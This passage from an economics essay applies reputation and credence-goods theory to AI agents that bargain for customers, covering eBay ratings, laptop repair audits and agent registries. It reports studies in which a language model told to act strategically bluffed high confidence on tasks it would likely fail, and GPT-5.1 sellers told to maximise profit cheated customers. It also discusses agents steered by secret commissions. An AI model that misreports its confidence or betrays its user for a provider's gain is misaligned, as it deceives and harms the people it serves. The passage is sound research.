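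This argument is hardest to make for free or very cheap agents. If a company earns nothing from a customer's return, losing her doesn't hurt it. If it earns money from her in other ways, such as selling her other products, it still has a reason to keep her. But if sellers pay it, its income may depend on serving her badly.

The same calculation covers disloyal agents, except that the provider's gain from cheating then includes what a seller pays it. Suppose customers discover one failure in twenty and the fee is $10. The provider in the example would not cheat just to save $2 on bargaining. But a secret commission above about $3.26 from a box supplier would be enough to make it accept a worse deal for the customer. That is less than 0.2% of the bakery's $2,100 order, and the supplier might gain $200 from the deal.

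A cheating provider may also take on many more customers before anyone notices. Klein and Leffler find that a high enough premium can still keep a provider honest unless it could expand enormously by cheating, by more than about 20 times if the interest rate between purchases is 5%. They expect reputation to work badly where a cheat can expand at little extra cost. This may be more of a problem for software than for a workshop, because an agent that skips most of the bargaining uses less computing, which frees capacity to serve more customers.

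### Harm that no customer can detect

If customers never discover failures, *q* is zero, and ρ and ρ' are both 1. Cheating then has no effect on the provider's chance of keeping the customer. The lowest δ that keeps the provider honest is ξ ÷ ξ, or 1, and any provider that discounts future profit falls short of it. A higher fee makes the customer's trust more valuable but doesn't help, because cheating doesn't put that trust at risk. More customers don't help either, because none of them can detect the harm.

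The deterrent fails before *q* reaches zero. In Klerman's competitive market, honest firms can't survive if the chance of detecting each bad unit is below a threshold that depends on the cost of quality relative to the cost of entering the market.

The average observation rate can also be misleading, because a provider can skip the effort only on orders where customers won't discover failures. Suppose customers discover a tenth of failures on standard boxes, which have list prices, but none on custom-printed boxes, which don't. If half the orders are of each kind, customers discover 5% of failures overall, which would be enough to keep the provider honest if the rate were the same for every order. But the provider can bargain properly for the standard boxes and skip the effort on the custom ones without losing any customers. Software that reads every order could easily sort them this way.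 A customer who understands this should pay no more for help with custom boxes than she would for an agent that accepts the first reasonable offer.

### Deterrents that don't depend on customers

Klein and Leffler deliberately left out the law to see what markets could do without it. An inspector with access to the provider's records can deter cheating that customers never discover. If she checks one purchase in 1,000 and fines the provider more than $2,000 each time she finds that it skipped the bargaining, cheating to save $2 no longer pays, even when *q* is zero. Enforced minimum standards also help. Shapiro found that they lower the premium on good products because they limit how bad a cheat's service can be. If every agent had to contact at least three suppliers, for example, a provider would save less by cheating.

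The law probably works better against disloyalty than against weak effort. A secret commission leaves a payment and a contract that a court can examine. A court would find it much harder to decide that an agent should have bargained for two more rounds, because it can't see the price the supplier would have accepted. Klein and Leffler expected contracts and courts to be the cheaper solution where a third party can measure quality easily.

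Many people care about honesty for its own sake. A manager who would give up $2 per purchase to avoid deceiving customers won't deceive them for a smaller gain, even if no one is checking. Engineers and sales staff see settings and supplier contracts that customers never see, and some may refuse to work on a scheme that steers orders to suppliers that pay commissions. But a company can replace people who refuse, and a large enough commission may outweigh a manager's scruples.

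Investors can also see more than customers can. Before buying shares, a fund may ask where the profits come from and decline to invest if they depend on undisclosed commissions, because a fine or scandal could destroy the company's value. This can restrain a provider long before any customer suspects a problem. But investors also share in the gains from cheating, and those who care only about returns have no reason to object if they are confident nobody will find out.

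## How beliefs about a provider form, fade and mislead

A customer can threaten to leave after a bad deal without holding any belief about the provider's type, but most customers do hold one and revise it as news comes in. Such beliefs can keep a provider honest more efficiently than the threat of leaving, but they can also fade, and in some markets they make the service worse.

### How a one per cent chance of honesty can be enough

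If customers are certain that a firm cares only about profit, a known closing date removes its reason to behave well, even in its first period. Two 1982 papers, Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, showed that a small doubt about the firm's motives can restore that reason.

In one example, a chain store faces a new rival in one town after another. A price war costs the store more than sharing the town, so rivals who are sure of its motives expect it to give way in the last town, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the first. But if rivals think there is a small chance that the store likes to fight, even a store that hates price wars gains by fighting the early rivals, because each fight keeps later rivals away.

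The same reasoning works for the bakery. Suppose the provider will close after 100 more purchases. It is either honest, and always bargains properly, or an opportunist that cares only about its $10 fees and the $2 it saves by skipping the work. After each purchase, the owner sees whether it bargained properly. She buys again only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that it will do so next time. On the last purchase an opportunist will skip the work, so she buys only if she is at least 50% confident that the provider is honest. With two purchases left, 25% is enough, because an opportunist wants the last fee and so bargains properly one time in three. Counting both types, she has an even chance of good service, and if she gets it, her confidence that the provider is honest rises to 50%.

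Each additional purchase still to come halves the confidence in the provider's honesty that an owner needs to buy. With seven purchases left, 0.8% is enough. An owner who starts out thinking the provider is 1% likely to be honest therefore buys the first 94 times, and an opportunist bargains properly for at least the first 93. After 93 good purchases she still thinks the provider is only 1% likely to be honest, because an opportunist would have done the same.

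### A guarantee for patient providers

Fudenberg and Levine's *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies Are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) doesn't need a known closing date. A provider can always choose to act as an honest one would, so in equilibrium it can't earn less than it would by doing that. The question is how long customers could go on mistrusting a provider that behaved well every time. If they see its conduct directly, there is a limit, *K*, on the number of such purchases, and the provider's average profit per purchase is at least:

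δ^K × *v* + (1 − δ^K) × *w*

Here *v* is its profit per purchase when customers trust it, *w* is the worst it can earn, and δ is its discount factor.

Suppose the provider earns $8 per purchase on a paid plan and loses $2 on a free plan, and the owner uses the paid plan only if she thinks the probability of proper bargaining is at least one half. If she thinks it is lower and the provider bargains properly anyway, her belief that the provider is honest more than doubles. Six doublings take that belief from 1% to 64%, so *K* is 6. At the δ of 0.976 used earlier for a quarterly buyer, the provider is guaranteed at least $6.64 per purchase. As δ approaches 1, the guarantee approaches $8.

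If customers see only noisy signs of the provider's conduct, the bound includes a small allowance for error and *K* is larger, but *K* still doesn't depend on δ. A patient enough provider therefore loses little by waiting, though the wait may be very long. Suppose, as before, that deals go well 95% of the time with effort and 60% without it, and that customers think a provider is either honest or never makes the effort. If customers discover every failure, an honest provider needs about 14 purchases on average to raise their belief that it is honest from 1% to 50%. If they discover one failure in twenty, it needs about 370, which would take the bakery more than 90 years.

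The guarantee fails if good and bad conduct produce the same visible signals. Fudenberg and Levine's argument shows that customers eventually predict correctly what they will see. An owner who believes that her agent accepts the first offer below her ceiling predicts that the order will close below her ceiling. It does, whether or not the agent bargained, so nothing contradicts her belief. She can stay on the free plan forever, and an honest provider cannot change her mind.

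Customers also learn from what other customers choose, and this can fail too. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) studies buyers who see every earlier buyer's choice but only a limited number of the seller's recent actions. In some equilibria, the seller gains nothing from its reputation, however patient it is. A very patient seller will work hard for even a tiny chance of winning the next buyer's trust, so buyers' choices can respond very weakly to its effort, and later buyers then learn little from those choices. Pei found that inspecting a small fraction of products can solve the problem if inspectors give the good ones a certificate that no bad product can get. Telling buyers only which of the inspected products were bad doesn't solve it.

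### How good names wear out

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that if customers see only noisy signs of a provider's conduct, the provider can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it would abandon if they knew its type.

Customers eventually find out that a provider is an opportunist. To stay hidden, it would need results that looked like an honest provider's over any length of time, so customers would have to expect it to bargain properly almost always. They would then put a failure down to bad luck, and a lapse would do the provider almost no harm. It would therefore lapse, and the failures would pile up until customers could tell it from an honest provider.

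The bakery example shows how a good reputation protects a provider whose work starts to get worse. Suppose customers are 99% sure that the provider is honest and think an opportunist would never bargain properly. A failure is then eight times as likely with an opportunist, so the first failure they discover lowers their confidence to 92.5%, the second to 61% and the third to 16%. If they think an opportunist would skip the work on only one order in ten, a failure is only 1.7 times as likely with an opportunist, and one discovered failure lowers their confidence to just 98.3%. Customers who discover every failure would need about 430 purchases on average before they thought a provider that skips one order in ten was as likely to be an opportunist as honest. If they discover one failure in twenty, they would need about 9,000.

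Cripps and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with Fudenberg and Levine's because it concerns the very long run. A patient provider can profit from a good name for decades before it fades. Good service can also continue after customers discover the provider's type, if the provider's fear of losing them is enough to sustain it. Cripps and colleagues extended their result to lasting relationships in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004).

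All these results assume that customers know how informative their evidence is. Suppose 2% of a provider's deals are known to have gone badly. That record fits an honest provider whose deals fail 5% of the time and whose customers discover 40% of the failures. It equally fits a provider that never makes the effort, whose deals fail 40% of the time and whose customers discover 5% of the failures. A longer record won't distinguish the two unless customers learn what share of failures they discover.

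Deb and Ishii's *Reputation Building under Uncertain Monitoring* (2025) shows that when customers are unsure how to read the evidence about a provider, a patient provider may fail to earn a trusted provider's profit, even if customers think it might be a type that always behaves well. That profit is guaranteed if customers also think it might be a type that keeps switching between actions that teach them how to read the evidence and actions that serve them directly. An AI provider might teach customers by regularly paying for outside quotes on a sample of their orders and publishing the results. Customers would then know how many bad deals they had been missing and could judge what a low number of complaints meant.

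### When the wish to look good spoils the advice

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which caring about reputation destroys the whole value of the service, whereas in the cases so far it has made providers behave better or has had no effect. The standard example is a mechanic who knows whether a car needs a new engine or just a tune-up. Customers see which repair he did but not which one the car needed. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine.

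Suppose half of all cars need a new engine, customers think there is a 10% chance that the mechanic is bad, and they stay away if that chance exceeds 50%. A bad mechanic replaces every engine and a good one replaces half, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. Four honest replacements would raise customers' suspicion from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%. At 47%, a good mechanic who replaces one more engine loses his business, so if he cares enough about future customers, he does a tune-up whatever the car needs. Customers foresee this and stop coming at 47%, since his diagnosis is now worthless. A mechanic at 31% would then lose his business by replacing one more engine, so the same thing happens at 31%, then at 18%, and finally at 10%. As a result, nobody hires him, although he is probably good and wants to help.

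*When is Reputation Bad?*, by Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), identifies two features that produce this result. Customers can decline to take part, and anything the expert could do to persuade them might also look like the work of a bad expert. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided if customers have long-run aims too, for example because they expect to return to the same mechanic. Wolitzky (2024) calls this kind of behaviour "pandering" in the lecture *Reputation in Markets*.

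An agent that makes deals could pander too. If a supplier offering cake boxes for $2,100 is close to bankruptcy and a financially sound one charges $2,300, the second offer is the better choice. But an agent would also choose the more expensive offer if that supplier paid the agent's provider a commission, and the owner sees only the price. A provider that wants to look loyal may therefore set its agent to pick the cheapest offer.

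### What motorists rewarded

Car inspections in California provide evidence of how customers react to results they can see. Drivers there needed an emissions certificate every two years, and the private garages that did the inspections also sold the repairs, so a garage could earn money by failing cars. An inspector could also help a car pass by warming it up first or by being lenient about equipment under the bonnet. Earlier work by Thomas Hubbard had shown that inspectors mostly helped cars pass, cutting the share that failed from about 40% to about 20%.

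Hubbard (2002), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, examined 7,519 vehicle inspections at 29 neighbouring firms in Fresno in 1992 and matched about a third of the cars to their inspections two years earlier. Among drivers who used one of these firms in both years, 71.7% of those who passed in 1990 returned to the same firm, compared with 55.9% of those who failed. After allowing for prices and types of firm, he estimated the figures at 70% and 54%, so customers were about 30% more likely to return after a pass.

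Drivers also avoided firms that failed many other people's cars, although regulators did not make those failure rates public. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a firm an average of $97.69 a month in inspection revenue.

Hubbard found that drivers who switched garages after failing an inspection chose the same kinds of firm as those who switched after passing. This suggests that they were reacting to the garage and not to something the failure had taught them about their car. He concluded that drivers thought garages differed greatly and had little evidence about each one. Their choices fitted a model in which each driver began by thinking that a garage's failure rate could be anything from 0% to 60%, and then saw two inspection results from it. Before seeing any results, such a driver would expect a failure rate of 30%. One failure would raise that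 to 40%, and one pass would lower it to about 26%.

These garages had a strong incentive to please customers, and it worked because a driver knows at once whether the car passed. The certificate was meant to show that the car was clean, but drivers rewarded garages for the pass itself, and inspectors passed cars that officials would have failed. A customer who stays with an agent because every order closes below her maximum price gives its provider the same kind of incentive, except that she is the one harmed by a poor result.

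### The Confidence Game

An agent may also influence beliefs directly by telling the customer how confident it is. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) modelled this in *The Confidence Game* and then tested a language model in the agent's role.

In each round of the game, a user has a task worth 1.00 to her. She can do it herself, which always succeeds but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent privately knows whether its chance of success is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one), and it reports high or low confidence. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy and a weak one 20%. Whether able or weak, an agent may be honest and always report truthfully, or strategic and report whatever earns the most fees. The user delegates if she thinks the chance of success is above 60%. She finds out whether the agent succeeded only if she delegates.

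She therefore judges honesty and ability together, and a single event can raise one belief and lower the other. The table shows this with the paper's numbers for a user who initially thinks that each trait is 50% likely and that strategic agents always claim high confidence.

| What the user has seen | Belief that it is honest | Belief that it is able | Chance of success if it next claims high confidence |
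|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| High confidence, then success | 46% | 75% | 68% |
| High confidence, then failure | 13% | 36% | 45% |
| Low confidence, so she did the task herself | 100% | 20% | 85% |

A success makes a client think the agent is more capable but slightly less honest, because strategic agents claim high confidence more often than honest ones do. An agent that admits that a task is hard loses the fee but gains a perfect reputation for honesty, and the client never sees it fail.

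Suppose a strategic agent gets a hard task. If it bluffs, it earns a fee now but keeps the user's trust for the next round only if it succeeds, which happens 15% of the time. If it admits the difficulty, it earns nothing now but is sure of the next fee. Bluffing pays if the weight the agent puts on the current round is more than 0.85 times the weight it puts on the next, or above about 0.46 if the two weights sum to 1. If the user trusts the agent so much that one failure wouldn't change her mind, bluffing pays at any weight.

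Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user believed every agent reported truthfully, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. An agent would then bluff about hard tasks, because it could do so without losing her trust. An impatient agent bluffs on every hard task. A patient agent bluffs on only some of them if a failure would make the user stop trusting it. How often it bluffs depends on what the user believes, and more patience doesn't make it bluff less. Agents may also understate their confidence, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

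### What the language model did

Arghal and colleagues ran the test on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told it that it was a strategic, able agent, what it would earn, what the user believed about it and its true chance of success. They tried each of 100 combinations of beliefs and weights 20 times on easy tasks and 20 times on hard ones. The model claimed high confidence 98% of the time on easy tasks and 56% of the time on hard ones, which it had been told it would probably fail.

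The model bluffed about 72% of the time in states where the theory predicts that a strategic agent would always bluff. Its estimates of what it would earn from each report, which it gave before choosing, explain much of the gap. On average, it put the chance that the user would delegate after a confident report at 68% in states where she was certain to delegate. It also predicted that a failure would damage its reputation, even in states where it could not do so.

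The 56% depends on the researchers' prompt, and other prompts for the same game gave rates as high as 86%. Arghal and colleagues note that a provider writes prompts its customers never see and could use them to raise or lower the rate.

A second test used real mathematics questions and didn't tell the model its chance of success. The model answered each question once normally and once as the agent in the game, for 1,088 pairs of answers. In the game its average stated confidence rose from 82% to 86%, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. When it claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time in the normal setting and 74% in the game. The researchers couldn't explain the fall in accuracy, so part of the wider gap between confidence and accuracy may come from the longer, more complicated prompt rather than the incentive to bluff.

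They also calculated that a user who took the agent's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% comes from information the bluffing removes from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed could recover at most the other 29%.

These figures are calculated for an ideal user, and no person played the game. She updates her beliefs perfectly and knows what share of agents are honest and able. She cares only about the current round, so she never delegates just to find out how good an agent is. A real customer might test a new agent with a few small tasks and so learn more than the model allows, but she might also be far worse at spotting a bluff.

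The model has only two rounds, and in the second a strategic agent always bluffs because it has no later fees to protect. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the last round can represent everything that would follow in a longer game. But they measured the language model's reports only in the first round and assumed full bluffing in the second, which accounts for about two-thirds of the user's loss. They also tested only one model and told it that it was strategic and would earn a fee. Their experiment therefore shows how such a model behaves when given that aim, but not how often commercial agents have it.

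The user also gets more information in the game than she would in a market for deals, because after delegating she learns whether the agent succeeded. The bakery's owner wouldn't learn whether her agent's confidence in a price was justified.

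## Customer ratings of services that customers cannot judge

The bakery's owner sees about four of her agent's deals a year, too few to judge it by. An online rating system lets her add the experience of thousands of other customers to her own. The system records outcomes under a name at almost no cost, but only the outcomes that customers noticed.

### What ratings did for eBay

On the auction site eBay, buyers usually pay strangers before the goods are sent. After each sale, buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 and add a one-line comment. Next to every listing, eBay showed the number of people who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated him negatively. Someone who buys old postcards can look at them when they arrive, so her rating reflects what she got.

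By 2005 at least 15 studies had tested whether good ratings brought higher prices. Most found some effect, but sellers with long records may also write better descriptions or stock better goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by working with an established postcard dealer who had a score above 2,000 and only one negative rating. From each of 200 pairs of similar lots, he sold one, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names with no record. Both lots had the same minimum price and the same service.

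In the 198 usable pairs, the dealer sold 63% of the lots under his own name and 56% under the new names. The researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.60 on a $20 lot, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 1% discount to a 19% premium. Such a premium gives an honest seller something to lose, as Klein and Leffler's theory requires.

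The team then bought lots from three of the new sellers and left one or two complaints that the goods weren't as described. In 35 more pairs, these complaints had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay. Yet complaints did predict a higher risk of further bad ratings. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller's record was clean, compared with 2.50% if it had one blemish. Buyers may not have looked beyond the total score, or 35 pairs may have been too few to detect a small effect.

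Established sellers had more to lose from a bad rating. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers and found that weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8% after a seller's first negative rating. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have about 122 four weeks later without the bad rating and 72 with it. Later negative ratings did much less damage but arrived 25% faster. They may have come faster because sellers try less hard after losing a perfect record, or because their service was already getting worse. In the second case, the first negative rating didn't cause the whole fall in sales.

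Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers collected more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay, as one would expect of firms with no future sales to protect. In an earlier paper with the same title, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) argued that sellers with bad records may leave and come back under a new name, and that others build up a good score cheaply by buying things before they start to sell.

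### Why almost everyone has a good score

Resnick and Zeckhauser reported that about half of eBay's buyers left a rating, and that sellers received a negative one only 1% of the time. Nearly every sale may have gone well, or unhappy buyers may have kept quiet.

Ratings can hide large differences between sellers when dissatisfied customers rarely leave them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of satisfied customers leave a positive rating and 10% of dissatisfied customers leave a negative one. A seller who disappoints 5 of every 100 customers gets an average of 57 positive ratings and 0.5 negative ones, so 99.1% of its ratings are positive. A seller who disappoints 15 of every 100 gets 51 positive ratings and 1.5 negative ones, so 97.1% are positive. The second seller disappoints three times as many customers, but its score is only two points lower.

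Nosko and Tadelis, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), suggested dividing positive ratings by all sales instead, so that a sale with no rating lowers the seller's score. In the example, the scores would be 57% and 51%. They tested this measure on eBay by ranking sellers who scored well on it higher in search results, and buyers became more likely to return to the site.

Fear of retaliation also discouraged buyers from leaving negative ratings. Sellers could rate buyers too, and eBay combined the ratings a person received in both roles, so a seller's retaliation could hurt the reputation of a buyer who also sold things. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings.

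Scores can also drift upwards. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2018) describes an online marketplace for freelance work where ratings rose over the years by more than improvements in the work could explain. Employers didn't want to harm the people they rated, and as high scores became normal, lower ones did more harm. Employers were more critical in private ratings, which workers couldn't see, but these also rose once the site began to publish their averages.

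These problems make it hard to tell good sellers from mediocre ones, even if every buyer knows what she received. With credence goods, even customers who readily leave honest reviews may give five stars to a seller who cheated them, because they cannot tell.

### Ratings of computer repair shops

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested whether ratings help customers who cannot judge the service they receive. They bought identical laptops and slightly loosened the memory modules, so that each laptop beeped and wouldn't start. A technician who opens the case can see the problem and fix it by pushing the modules back in, with no new parts. People posing as customers took the laptops to repair shops in Germany. A real customer would get back a working laptop and a bill, and couldn't tell whether she had paid for unnecessary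 work.

In the first round, in Bonn, Munich and three other cities, the researchers emailed each shop before the visit and varied the message. Customers who gave no diagnosis and no price limit paid €38 on average. Those who wrongly guessed that the main board had failed paid €67, excluding one bill for €450. Those who told the shop to go ahead if the repair cost less than €200 paid €87, more than twice what the first group paid for the same repair. The bakery's owner also names a limit, but to her own agent, and it protects her only if the agent keeps it from the supplier.

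The researchers looked up the shops' online ratings only after this round. Shops with more bad reviews had charged more, and the difference was largest when the customer had given a wrong diagnosis or a high limit. This suggests that the badly rated shops exploited customers' ignorance and weren't simply expensive.

A second round of the test, in Berlin in 2017, covered the 58 shops with at least three reviews on Yelp or Google. Every shop fixed the laptop. Shops with an average rating above the median charged €43.48, while those below it charged €59.52, or 37% more. The evidence is only moderately strong. The p-value was 0.05 in a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.10 in a two-sided test. But the price difference was in the same direction in both rounds.

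### What the reviewers were rating

Two assistants read about 3,000 reviews of the Berlin shops and noted what each one praised or criticised. Of these reviews, 36% called the staff friendly and 33% called them competent. About 26% called the shop cheap and 4% called it expensive.

The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in star ratings each kind of comment explained. Comments on friendliness accounted for about a third of the variation that all the comments together explained, and comments on whether the repair worked accounted for slightly less than a third. Price accounted for 13% based on one assistant's notes and 24% based on the other's. Reviewers mostly judged how the staff treated them and whether the computer worked, yet the shops they rated higher also tended to charge less for the same repair.

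The likely explanation is that the same shops tend to be rude, careless and dishonest. Kerschbamer and colleagues mention research in personality psychology that links honesty with agreeableness. An owner who loses his temper with customers may also be more willing to pad their bills, so a review of his manners is indirect evidence about his billing.

An AI agent's good manners aren't necessarily a sign of honesty, since a provider can give a friendly tone to an agent that bargains badly or takes commissions. In the negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, agents with warmer instructions claimed less value in the deals they reached, so good manners might even predict worse prices. Nobody seems to have measured whether negotiating agents with higher customer ratings get better prices.

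The repair customers also had evidence that a user of an agent lacks. They knew whether the laptop started, and shops differ in how often they fix harder faults. In another German experiment, by Bindra and colleagues, only 75% of repairs succeeded. The equivalent for a negotiating agent is whether it closed a deal, but even the weakest models in Liang and Xu's negotiations did so 97% of the time, so users can learn little from it about which agent is better. A repair customer can also compare the bill with the shop's diagnosis fee, what a friend paid or the price of a new laptop. If she feels overcharged, she knows to blame the shop, because it set the price and received the money. When an agent pays too much for boxes, the money goes to the supplier, and the owner may blame the supplier or the cardboard market.

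### Fake reviews and the filter

Yelp uses software to recommend the reviews it considers reliable and set aside the rest. It recommended only 23% of its reviews of the Berlin shops. Of those, 54% gave five stars, compared with 76% of the reviews it set aside.

Kerschbamer and colleagues estimated that a shop's first Yelp-recommended good review was associated with a price about €12 lower, and its first recommended bad review with a price about €17 higher. The first good review among those Yelp had set aside was associated with a price about €10 higher, as one would expect if dishonest shops wrote or paid for some of their own good reviews. Good reviews on Google, which doesn't divide reviews in this way, were associated with lower prices, but bad ones showed no clear relation to price. The exact amounts are uncertain because the calculation included only 58 shops and six kinds of review.

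Customers can't easily tell fake reviews from genuine ones. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite an online experiment in Britain by Akesson and colleagues (2022), in which fake reviews led people to choose worse products. A banner warning about fake reviews reduced the loss by 44%.

### Laboratory markets

In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter compared the same market with and without reputation in the laboratory, which field studies can't easily do. Each customer had a big problem or a small one, with equal chances, and only the seller knew which. A large treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem. A small treatment cost him 2 and solved only the small one. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and she could earn 1.6 by staying out of the market. In the competitive version, four sellers set prices and four customers chose among them for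 16 rounds.

A seller could cheat by giving the small treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), by giving the large one for a small problem, or by charging for the large treatment after giving the small one (overcharging). Customers found out about undertreatment because their problem remained, but they couldn't detect overcharging.

Some customers could recognise a seller from earlier rounds and remember how he had treated them, but they never learned how he had treated others. Sellers whom customers could recognise undertreated 64% of big problems, compared with 73% for other sellers, and overcharged in 62% of cases, compared with 79%. More customers entered the market, but the share of possible gains from trade that it achieved rose only from 13% to 14%. That share reached 34% when customers could verify which treatment they had received but could not recognise the seller.

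A public record of sellers' past behaviour, such as a rating site, might reduce fraud more than customers' private memories do. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel tested this in *Price Competition and Reputation in Credence Goods Markets* (2016) and found that giving customers more information about past behaviour didn't necessarily reduce fraud. Fraud was more common when sellers competed on price, which cuts their margins, than when prices were fixed.

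In experiments by Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), reputation helped less than theory predicted, but it also did little of the harm that Ely and Välimäki described, where honest experts give bad advice to protect their image.

### Markets where language models buy and sell

Economists have since run the same game with AI models in place of people. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both sellers and customers. They met only once, so reputation could not affect their choices. No customer approached any seller unless the rules required sellers to solve the customer's problem.

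Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to a language model and choose its aim. Many told it to maximise the joint gains of buyer and seller, and many others their own profit. When customers could see which aim a seller had chosen, they favoured sellers who chose joint gains, and the market did much better. The improvement disappeared when the aim was hidden. Customers in this experiment could rely on what they were shown, whereas a customer of a commercial agent would have to trust the provider's description of the agent's instructions.

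Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, did vary reputation, by letting customers recognise sellers in some markets and not in others. They also varied the aim they gave the sellers. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for all eight players and ran 15 markets of 16 rounds in each condition. The table compares the results without any legal protection for customers with those of the people in the 2011 experiment. "Known" means that customers could recognise sellers.

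| Sellers | Undertreatment, unknown | Undertreatment, known | Share of possible gains, unknown | Share of possible gains, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated aim | 100% | 87% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own profit | 100% | 100% | 50% | 19% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise joint gains | 6% | 3% | 87% | 85% |

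The seller's aim affected undertreatment far more than reputation did. One sentence in the seller's instructions cut undertreatment from 100% to almost zero, while a customer's memory changed it by at most 13 percentage points.

Reputation left customers worse off when sellers were told to maximise their own profit. The four customers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with $160 when they couldn't recognise sellers and the $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. They could see when a seller had left their problem unsolved and could have avoided that seller in the next round, but they looked mainly at the price and kept buying if it was low enough. When people use AI agents to choose other agents, good records will help only if the choosing agent uses them.

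These results come from one model given short instructions, and a different model might punish cheats more reliably. Erlei and Meub showed customers only their own history, so neither experiment shows what public ratings would do in a market of AI agents.

### What five stars would measure

The Berlin reviews suggest how a negotiating agent might get its score. Based on one assistant's notes, a review that called a shop friendly, successful and expensive would give it about 3.9 stars on average, while one that called it unfriendly, successful and cheap would give it 3.1. Based on the other assistant's notes, the averages would be 2.8 and 2.4. A customer who was overcharged without noticing would simply call the shop friendly and successful, and such a review would average above 4.8 stars based on either assistant's notes.

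A five-star score for an agent would therefore mostly measure whether it finished the job, how pleasant it was to use and whether it made mistakes that customers could see, such as ordering the wrong size of box. This would help customers avoid the worst agents. But it would be a poor guide to whether a better agent would have paid $1,900 instead of $2,100. In Project Deal, for example, participants rated the deals of the stronger and weaker models as almost equally fair. The score would be an even worse guide to loyalty, since a disloyal agent can be just as quick and polite as an honest one.

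Competition for high ratings could lead providers to offer agents that close deals quickly and avoid arguments, much as California's garages passed cars on emissions tests to keep drivers coming back.

A review is more informative when the customer has compared prices. Suppose a baker's agent pays $2,100 for boxes, and she then finds the same boxes for $1,900. With the success rates assumed earlier for good and bad agents, and if customers were equally likely to report good and bad comparisons, her one report would cancel out about 118 positive reviews from customers who knew only that the price was below a generous limit. A rating site that averages the stars would give her report the same weight as each of the others.

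## Public rating registries for AI agents

A bad rating deters a seller only if the seller wants to keep the name attached to it. A computer repair shop can't easily abandon its name because it has a lease and regular customers, but someone who runs an AI agent can delete it and register the same software under a new name within minutes. Developers have still built public registries where anyone can list and rate agents, and the first measurements of what these registries contain appeared in 2026.

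### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses markets in which anyone can freely change their name. A cheat with a bad record can return under a new name, and customers can't tell him from an honest newcomer. If customers trusted newcomers fully, a bad record would do a cheat no harm, so customers have to treat newcomers worse than sellers with a good history. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". The social cost in the title is that honest newcomers are treated worse too. Friedman and Resnick proved that if people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation.

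The bakery example shows how large the dues must be. Skipping the bargaining saves the provider $2 but, if the bakery discovers one failure in twenty, raises the chance of losing the bakery's trust by 1.75 percentage points. For a provider with a δ of 0.976, that trust is worth about $303, which is enough to keep it honest. But a provider that could return under a new name and be trusted at once would lose nothing by cheating. To keep it honest, starting again must cost at least 2 ÷ (0.976 × 0.0175), or about $117. That is the profit on nearly 15 purchases, and an honest newcomer would have to give it up too.

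Friedman and Resnick considered two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which allows customers to treat newcomers well from the start but shuts out people who can't afford it. The other is a free pseudonym that nobody can replace. A trusted body would issue one to each person, using encryption so that it couldn't link the pseudonym to the person.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, suggest that AI agents with no record might have to put up larger deposits or start with low-risk tasks. They also propose a separate record for each kind of work, so that an agent with 500 successful debugging jobs doesn't look qualified for a security audit. They have not tested the design, and they say that the right balance between protecting customers and admitting newcomers is still unknown.

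### How ERC-8004 works

The largest experiment with public ratings for agents runs on blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain and anyone can add to for a fee. ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents on blockchains, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. By October, people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchains, according to Zhang, Luo and Kate's *AgentValve* (2026).

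The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a digital token that points to a file describing the agent's services. The owner can transfer the token, and since ratings are attached to the identity, a buyer would presumably also get the agent's rating history.

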